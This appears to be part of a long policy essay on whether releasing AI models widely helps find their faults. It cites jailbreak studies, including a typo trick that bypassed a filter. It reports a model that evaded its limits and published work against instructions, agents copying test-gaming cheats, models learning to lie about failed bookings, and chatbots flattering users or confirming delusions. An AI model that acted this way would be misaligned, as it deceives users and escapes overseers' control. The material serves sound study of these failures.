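Most of the remedies that OpenAI announced take effect before a release. It would test for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers, treat behavioural faults as grounds for stopping a launch, and in some cases add a trial stage in which volunteers give direct feedback. But the company did learn from the public how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which no panel of experts could have told it. It said it had not seen this nearly as much a year earlier.

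### Distress among ChatGPT's users

There had been earlier signs of this. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of odd emails, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. The senders described incredible conversations with ChatGPT, which they felt understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. They thought something wonderful had happened and weren't complaining, so someone else had to recognize that they might be unwell.

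OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how common these problems were. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society used that figure to put the first two groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people. If the shares were the same among the 1.2 billion users of September 2026, the numbers would be 840,000 and 1.8 million.

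Some people in every population are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will use any popular chatbot, so these figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The estimates are also uncertain. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and OpenAI warned that its numbers might change a lot as its methods improved.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in real conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide and self-harm by about 65%. It did not publish how often ChatGPT responded badly in these conversations before or after the update, which one would need to know to judge the harm. The cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and with over a million people a week having such conversations, the difference is large.

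OpenAI's test results also show an improvement, but they need careful reading. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. A low score for the previous model was almost guaranteed, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, as it explained in an addendum to its safety documentation for GPT-5. The 27% is therefore not as bad as it looks beside OpenAI's promise in May to treat personal conversations with great care. Clinicians who compared the replies themselves found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

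OpenAI found bad responses, built tests from them and improved the model, so the feedback loop worked, but it was slow. The estimates came almost 35 months after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. OpenAI already tested its models' answers about suicide, but it added emotional dependence and other mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests only with the October announcement, even though its researchers had been studying dependence for some time. The company "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening", according to the New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

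The problem could have been found with far fewer than hundreds of millions of users. By OpenAI's own figures, a random group of 10,000 users would include about seven people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 15 with signs of suicidal planning. Clinicians who followed such a group for six months, with the users' consent, could have seen how the conversations developed and asked people how they were. The group would have to consist of ordinary users, because company staff and professional testers are probably less likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

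On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public by calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The complaints mention encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice and, more recently, the break-in at Hugging Face. Florida had sued in June, and British Columbia in September. OpenAI replied by pointing to its parental controls and protections for teenagers, and said that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

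Another 33 lawsuits were before a single judge in San Francisco at the start of December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most of them alleged strict product liability, negligence or wrongful death. Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter rules on defective products.

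One of these suits concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. His father alleges that the boy told ChatGPT in late March that he was having suicidal thoughts, and that it romanticised death instead of ending the conversation. A single case can't show how often a model fails, but if his account is accurate, the improvements OpenAI had announced five months before these conversations failed in the kind of case they were meant for. Lawsuits are also a bad way for a developer to learn about a fault, since they usually begin after someone has been seriously harmed.

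### Jailbreaks that users shared

Users in the cases so far mostly found faults by accident, but people write jailbreak prompts deliberately to find weaknesses. A user adds this kind of text to a forbidden question so that the model ignores its rules and answers.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 user accounts had shared on Reddit, Discord and other websites between December 2022 and December 2023. About 79% of the accounts had shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. Bug bounties show a similar pattern, and of these cases, this one is probably the best support for the idea that many different people find more faults. Still, 803 accounts is fewer than one in 100,000 of the people using ChatGPT each week in 2023. The study covered only some of the places where people share prompts, but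 even ten times as many contributors would be a tiny fraction of the public.

OpenAI could easily learn of these faults, since its staff could read the prompts on Reddit, but correcting them took much longer. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the largest jailbreaking communities on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. They combined the prompts with questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, ranging from malware to legal advice.

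| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak, on average | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

For most of the year, the prompts kept working almost as well as before. In tests, five of them succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

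In November, the model answered fewer forbidden questions with a jailbreak attached than without one. It even refused to say what one plus one is if the question came with a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. They got round it easily by putting typing errors into 10% of the words, which raised the success rate of the best prompt from 48% to 86%. OpenAI had blocked the particular texts that users had shared, but much of the underlying weakness remained.

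Later research is more encouraging, within limits. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on 2.2 million conversations between people and chatbots. In the large subset with useful dates, users' messages stayed about as toxic over time, but the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely stayed that way. The researchers attribute the change to updates of OpenAI's models. But Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks worked almost as well as before on the version from that same month. The two results are compatible because Creo and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful when software rated both the user's message and the reply as toxic. This method catches insults and slurs but would miss a polite, accurate answer to a dangerous question.

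*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 models and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave the attacker what the question asked for. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within the same model family. This suggests that developers correct weaknesses as they become known. It doesn't show that wide release revealed those weaknesses, since some methods come from academic research. The results are also weak evidence about methods that nobody has published yet.

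A few hundred paid testers might have found many of the jailbreaks of 2023, and would have reported them to OpenAI without showing everyone else how to use them. They would probably have missed some, because hobbyists on a forum borrow from one another and work for months without pay. But the public release let anyone use the jailbreaks as soon as OpenAI could learn of them, and for at least half a year attackers made better use of that information than OpenAI did.

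### What OpenAI's own staff found in 2026

In the first half of 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a new model that could work alone for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to give up, and that it sometimes got past limits OpenAI had placed on it. In some cases each step looked acceptable by itself, but the steps together led to something that nobody would have approved.

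Monitored use by staff revealed this behavior, which OpenAI's existing tests had not, and the company suspended access to the model. It then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole of a task and can pause it. To check the monitor, OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

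OpenAI says that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is fair if the term means releasing a model, learning from its use and improving it before going further. The case supports the premise that some faults appear only in real use, and it is one of the better examples of a developer recognising a fault and correcting it before more people had access. But it does not support the premise about numbers. OpenAI credits the discovery to the deployment being "limited and monitored". "Iterative deployment" here refers to a trial among employees, so its success is not evidence for rapid release to a hundred million people or more, which Altman has defended with the same argument.

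A defender of wide release could rightly reply that employees of an AI company write software and do research, so they would not have discovered how a model behaves when it runs a hospital's appointments or a family's finances. This limits what OpenAI can conclude from a few weeks without incident. If the model still evades its safeguards in one task out of 10,000, and staff give it 1,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that they will see no evasion. More use would help, and more varied use would help more. A few thousand outside companies that agreed to close monitoring would provide a lot of both, so OpenAI would not need to go straight from a few employees to the general public.

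The trial caused some harm even at this size. Once, the model published some of its work on a public website after its users had told it to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen the work and used it in their own submissions. This time the leak was a useful technical idea, and the model got round OpenAI's own restrictions. If the company had relied on the public to discover the same tendency, many of the systems involved would have belonged to its customers.

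## Which faults are ordinary users unable to see?

Developers can correct a fault only after somebody recognises it as one. People could see that Bing's chatbot had turned hostile, and many could see that GPT-4o was flattering them. But users may enjoy a fault, or lack the skill or time to check for it. The harm may fall on somebody else or build up over months, and some faults arise only when many AI systems work together. Adding more users doesn't help much in these cases, and may make things worse if the developer trains its models on what users approve of.

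### Advice that people like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when people ask a chatbot about a quarrel. They found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

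The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that did one or the other. Flattery made people surer they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

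Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the model more and often described it as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the flattery swayed them just as much.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. The researchers also could not know who had been at fault in the real quarrels, and they measured people's intentions, not their actions. But these limitations don't change the finding about ratings. A developer that relied on ratings would have concluded that the flattering chatbot was the better product.

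Ratings from real conversations show much the same thing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. In one group of conversations, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

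Only about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, but at 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Milder cases are far more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient standard and the figures are rough.

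The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. These low ratings are unsurprising because the researchers identified many of the cases by the user's regret, but they do suggest that developers would learn more by asking people a week later than at the time.

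### Errors that look right

Users can miss a fault that they would dislike if they noticed it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to write six short programs with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements in the other two. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they left 43 of the 71 hidden defects unrepaired. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

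Advanced programmers repaired 57% of the hidden defects and beginners repaired 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no difference, so people may not get better at catching these faults simply by using the tools. The share of hidden defects that participants repaired rose from 28% to 51% after the researchers showed them how their programs had done on the first three tasks. Finding out what they had missed may have helped, though some of the improvement may be due to practice, and ordinary users seldom get this kind of feedback.

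Experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), they caught 44% of those that researchers had planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

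When a user doubts an answer and asks the model to think again, the model may back down merely because it was questioned. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this looks the same from the outside as a real correction.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued that training can make such errors harder to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model using scores from a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. Wen and colleagues had 35 people judge answers about long stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. After the training, people approved more of the model's answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted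 rose by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

This result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that Wen and colleagues' code cut the stories so short in training that the model could not have worked out the answer to roughly 87% of the questions. The second model, which scored the answers, never saw the stories, so training could reward an answer for sounding persuasive but not for being right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher scores without becoming more accurate. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

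Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does. But even before this training, people accepted over 40% of the wrong answers about the stories, so they already had trouble checking an answer in three minutes.

### When users' approval trains the next model

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on feedback from users rather than paid raters has led real products to mislead people. A user judges advice about their own life, in a conversation that may reveal a good deal about them, while a paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's questions, and the model has no information about the rater.

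Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on ratings from simulated users, then repeatedly let it talk to more of them and trained it on the new ratings. In one set-up, the users told the model about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made only 2% of these users susceptible, meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging them. After training, the model encouraged the susceptible users but still gave the others sensible advice. It could tell them apart by what their background descriptions suggested about their character.

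This counts against the idea that a larger public will find more faults. The model gave the bad advice only to people who liked it, so the 98% of users who would have objected never saw it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the problem, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

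No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. A company would also normally combine users' ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did in the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users. The experiments show that the process can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products.

Anthropic's study provides milder evidence. Sharma and colleagues chose among Claude's replies to 360 artificial prompts using a model that scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much. Selection by the scoring model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did not correct for it either.

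Even if a developer ignores ratings, users can still shape the next model through what they publish. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, point out that people post the outputs they like and throw away the rest, and the next model trains on web text that includes those posts. They proved that training on outputs selected this way is a form of reinforcement learning, even if nobody intends it.

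The proof starts from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that changes the model at each step in the direction of the average of r × ∇log π(y). Here π(y) is the probability that the model produces output y, r is the reward for that output, and ∇log π(y) is the direction of change that makes y more likely. If r is 1 for every output that people keep and 0 for every output that they discard, the discarded outputs contribute nothing, and the change points in the same direction as ordinary training on the kept outputs. Users' choices about what to keep therefore act as an implicit reward.

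To see how strong the effect could be, the researchers put a small model through five rounds of this on planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. An automatic checker replaced the users and kept only valid solutions. The model more than doubled the number of puzzles it could solve of each of the three kinds they tried. If people mostly keep computer code that works, wide use could improve later models in much the same way.

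But people may also keep an answer because it flatters them or proves them right. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the hidden reward could conflict with a model's safety training, but they did not test this. With more users, the selection would depend less on individual whims, but a preference that most users share would remain.

### Harm to other people, and harm that builds up

A person who receives no apology after a quarrel may never learn that a chatbot advised against one. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Some of these users decided to end relationships directly because of what Claude had said. Other people's thoughts and feelings were also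 the most common subject of the distorted beliefs found in that study.

In some of these cases the partner may have been abusive, and leaving may have been the right decision. The chatbot and anyone who reads the log have only the user's side of the story. Neither research team asked the absent people what had happened to them, so there is little direct evidence of how often or how badly they are harmed. Other non-users are better placed to complain. A company may well notice when an AI agent breaks into its computers, and it has good reason to tell the developer.

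People can miss harm that builds up slowly, even when it happens to them. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment, and one said that AI made work faster but "my coding skills are getting rusty". This person had noticed, but others may not until they have to work without the tool. Sharma and colleagues suggest that repeated small distortions can also add up, as people act on beliefs or values that aren't really theirs and end up in situations they would not have chosen.

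The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for such distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell why. New versions of Claude came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Detecting a slow, widespread effect can require a very large group, which is a point in favour of wide release. Suppose chatbot advice raised the share of couples who separate in a given year from 5% to 5.2%. Among ten million couples, that would mean 20,000 more separations, but none of those couples could know that they would otherwise have stayed together. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 190,000 couples with access to the chatbot and as many without it, so a few thousand testers would be far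 too few.

But if a developer gives a new model to everyone in the same week, it has no comparison group. If it instead gave the model to a random half of its users for the first six months, it could learn much more about such effects while exposing fewer people to them.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Users increasingly hand work to groups of AI agents and see only the result. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code merely to pass a test and told them to report any task they could not complete.

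Only 7% of agents broke this rule when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read one another's code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The system accepted any code that passed the tests, so cheats that passed the faulty test looked like approved practice.

Catching cheats didn't reliably stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. Once it had accepted one, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

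Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, this time without labels. Where honest agents gave no warning, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

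These results may not hold for all models or kinds of work. The first 14 experiments used one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. But Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model copies more may depend on the set-up.

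A customer who ordered the program would see code that passed every test. A customer who discovered one cheat would probably still not know where it came from, particularly if the agents had picked it up from code shared by another company's agents. Testing a single agent would not reveal the problem either. Vaid recommends that developers also test how agents behave when they can see one another's graded work, a test they can run before a release.

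### What researchers and developers can see

Defenders of wide release can fairly say that researchers can learn from use without relying on users' own judgement. Sharma and colleagues analysed logs of conversations and found harmful patterns in some that users had rated highly. Cheng and colleagues tested models that companies had already released. Vaid also used released models, and didn't need inside knowledge of how the companies had trained them.

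Outside researchers are users in a sense, but they can do their work without a billion other users. Vaid could have run the same experiments if OpenAI and Anthropic had given access only to researchers. Wide release probably encourages such work, since more researchers can use the model and have a reason to care about its faults, but it doesn't give them the conversation logs. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for classifying conversations so that others could study different chatbots, but only the companies that run those chatbots can apply them on the same scale.

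The case for real use is strongest for emotional dependence, which testers can hardly simulate. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' study at Anthropic had given Claude a name and an anniversary date, and kept files to preserve its personality between conversations. Others asked it whether to shower or eat first. But the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could see that somebody was dependent, not how the dependence had developed.

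A long study of consenting users, like the one that could have revealed the distress among ChatGPT's users, would fill that gap without involving the whole public. If about 200,000 people each started one conversation a day, they would produce as many conversations in a week as Anthropic examined. That group would be far larger than any panel of testers, but only about one in 6,000 of the people who use ChatGPT each week.

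A developer that finds a fault of this kind also has to be willing to correct it. In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who used the flattering chatbot rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher than people who used the critical one. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, after many users complained. If a model's flattery is slightly less obvious, few users will complain, and the company may lose customers by making the model more honest.

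## Does wide access help attackers more than defenders?

OpenAI's case for wide release depends on keeping the harm done along the way bounded, including harm from people who deliberately misuse AI. Asked on a Politico podcast in October 2026 how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's, Altman said he would accept some "bad things", as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. He would not give up the technology's benefits and people's agency to prevent every major hack and scam, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude, more good stuff than bad stuff". He would accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", but not catastrophic ones.

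People often accept similar tradeoffs. For example, hardly anybody wants to ban telephones, even though they help fraudsters. But comparing the number of good and bad uses isn't very informative if one bad use can outweigh a million good ones. Also, the people who lose their savings to a scam are often not the people who enjoyed the benefits. Altman's exception for catastrophes deals with the first problem only if somebody can tell in advance which risks are catastrophic.

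Hacking shows how hard it is to decide which harms to tolerate, since two leading developers seem to draw the line in different places. OpenAI's Sam Altman counted major hacks among the things he would tolerate. By the time he said so, Anthropic was giving its strongest hacking model only to selected organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that for most of the newest of these organisations, a major attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people.

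### The risk that a release adds

The marginal risk of releasing an AI system is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already pose. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, and a hundred online videos do too, the chatbot's marginal risk is close to zero, even if burglars do a lot of harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, assesses how common it already is and how well existing defences work against it, then looks for evidence that the release makes it worse. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend themselves against the added threat, and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

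Criminals sent billions of fraudulent emails before chatbots existed, and email providers block many such emails by checking who sent them, regardless of the text. If scammers' main difficulty is collecting the money without getting caught, a model that writes better emails helps them little. A model that can hold a thousand convincing phone calls at once probably helps them more, because labour used to limit how many people they could talk to.

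The method can miss how risk builds up when developers apply it to one release after another. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 5% over the one before, none of them looks alarming, but the risk ends up 63% higher. Every company in the race can also argue, perhaps correctly, that a rival will release something similar in six months, so its own release adds only six months of extra risk.

The benefit to defenders should also be measured by what a new model adds to the tools they already have. A defender who has a good tool for finding flaws gains less than one who has none, so whether a release is worthwhile depends on what it adds for both attackers and defenders.

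### What tips the balance

The answer depends partly on how many defenders would go without the model if its developer kept it from the public. Attackers can choose their targets, but everyone who runs a computer system has to defend it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. By then it had chosen about 200 organisations to receive them.

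The speed of repair also matters, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody writes a patch and users install it. Once a patch is published, attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the ratings firm Moody's found in October 2026 that flaws attackers were already exploiting typically took three months to patch.

Attackers may also need only one success. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker finds ten of them at random. If the maintainers have already fixed 90 of the 100, there is still a 67% chance that the attacker has found an unfixed one. If they have fixed 99, the chance is 10%. Real searches aren't random, though. Two people who use the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours whoever gets the model first, though defenders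 benefit only if they fix what they find.

All of this assumes that a fix exists. Programmers can usually repair a software flaw once they know about it, and copying the repair to a million machines costs almost nothing. Defending against a new pathogen takes much longer. In the Covid pandemic, regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. Only a few laboratories and companies can do such work, so giving the public a model that can design pathogens would create many possible attackers and hardly any more defenders. A developer could give those laboratories and companies access without releasing the model publicly.

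### What threat reports can tell us

Developers of hosted models publish reports on the misuse they catch. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them. The next month, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, although some of the passwords it reported finding did not work.

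These reports show that serious misuse happens and that developers can stop some of it. They can't show how much there is, because they cover only people who got caught and nobody who runs open-weight models on their own computer. Forty networks could be most of the total or a tiny part of it. The reports also don't show how much risk AI adds, since the same hackers might have broken into the same companies with other tools, perhaps a little more slowly. OpenAI's three-to-one ratio counts uses and doesn't measure losses, which can differ greatly between uses. Somebody who checks a suspicious message protects one person, while a scammer can send the product of one conversation to thousands.

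Counting successful attacks would be more informative. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe argues from long experience in the industry that AI has not caused a surge in attackers' success, which was already too high. He says attackers could generally get into a network when they wanted to, so having more unknown flaws to exploit doesn't help them much. If a shortage of flaws had been holding them back, breaches should have risen sharply by now.

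Saxe grants that many break-ins go unnoticed, but he doubts that a large increase could stay hidden. His argument is reasonable for break-ins at companies, but it is weaker for scams, which victims often don't report, and it doesn't address rarer and worse attacks. He was also writing when the most capable hacking models were not freely available, so the restrictions he opposes may partly explain why no large increase had been seen.

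### Anthropic withholds Mythos

The closest thing to an experiment on these questions began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon's cloud division, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and committed $100 million in free use of the model, along with $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

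Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reviewed the evidence for the model's abilities. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the test. Mythos Preview had also found a way to crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

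OpenAI, the main advocate of wide release, announced soon afterwards that it would not give the public its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, either.

Anthropic explained its decision in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, and that without them almost anyone would soon be able to attack flawed software cheaply. On 2 June it expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

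A week later the public got the same underlying model under another name. The foreign-policy institute behind Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes what happened next:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5, which was Mythos with safeguards. If a question touched on hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic also guarded against distillation, in which somebody trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, but in those cases it switched models without telling the user.
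- **11 June:** After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible too.
- **12 June:** Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak that worked on Fable. The White House put Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to comply with and withdrew both products altogether.

Somebody took three days to get round safeguards that Anthropic had thought strong enough for a public launch. A defender of wide release could say that real use exposed this fault. But Anthropic did not need a public launch to get Amazon's help with testing, because Amazon's cloud division was already a Glasswing partner.

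The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, stayed limited to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetting security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists, and released Fable 5.2, again the same model with safeguards, to everybody.

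By then the safeguards did not seem to make the public version, Fable 5.2, much worse at ordinary work. It scored 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. That is only one test, and the loss is presumably much larger for unvetted users who want to do security research.

Anthropic's ordinary models were also catching up. On one of its hacking tests, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. A developer that tried to keep such abilities from the public by withholding models would soon have to withhold its standard commercial product. Anthropic now relies on safeguards and vetting instead, so another successful jailbreak would matter a great deal.

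### Thousands of flaws and few repairs

After a month, Anthropic reported that the partners who owned their code had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Open-source software was harder to patch because volunteers maintain much of it. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

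In the three weeks before that update, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code without going through volunteers. So a weaker model whose users could fix the flaws themselves may have led to more repairs than a stronger one whose users had to ask someone else. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws.

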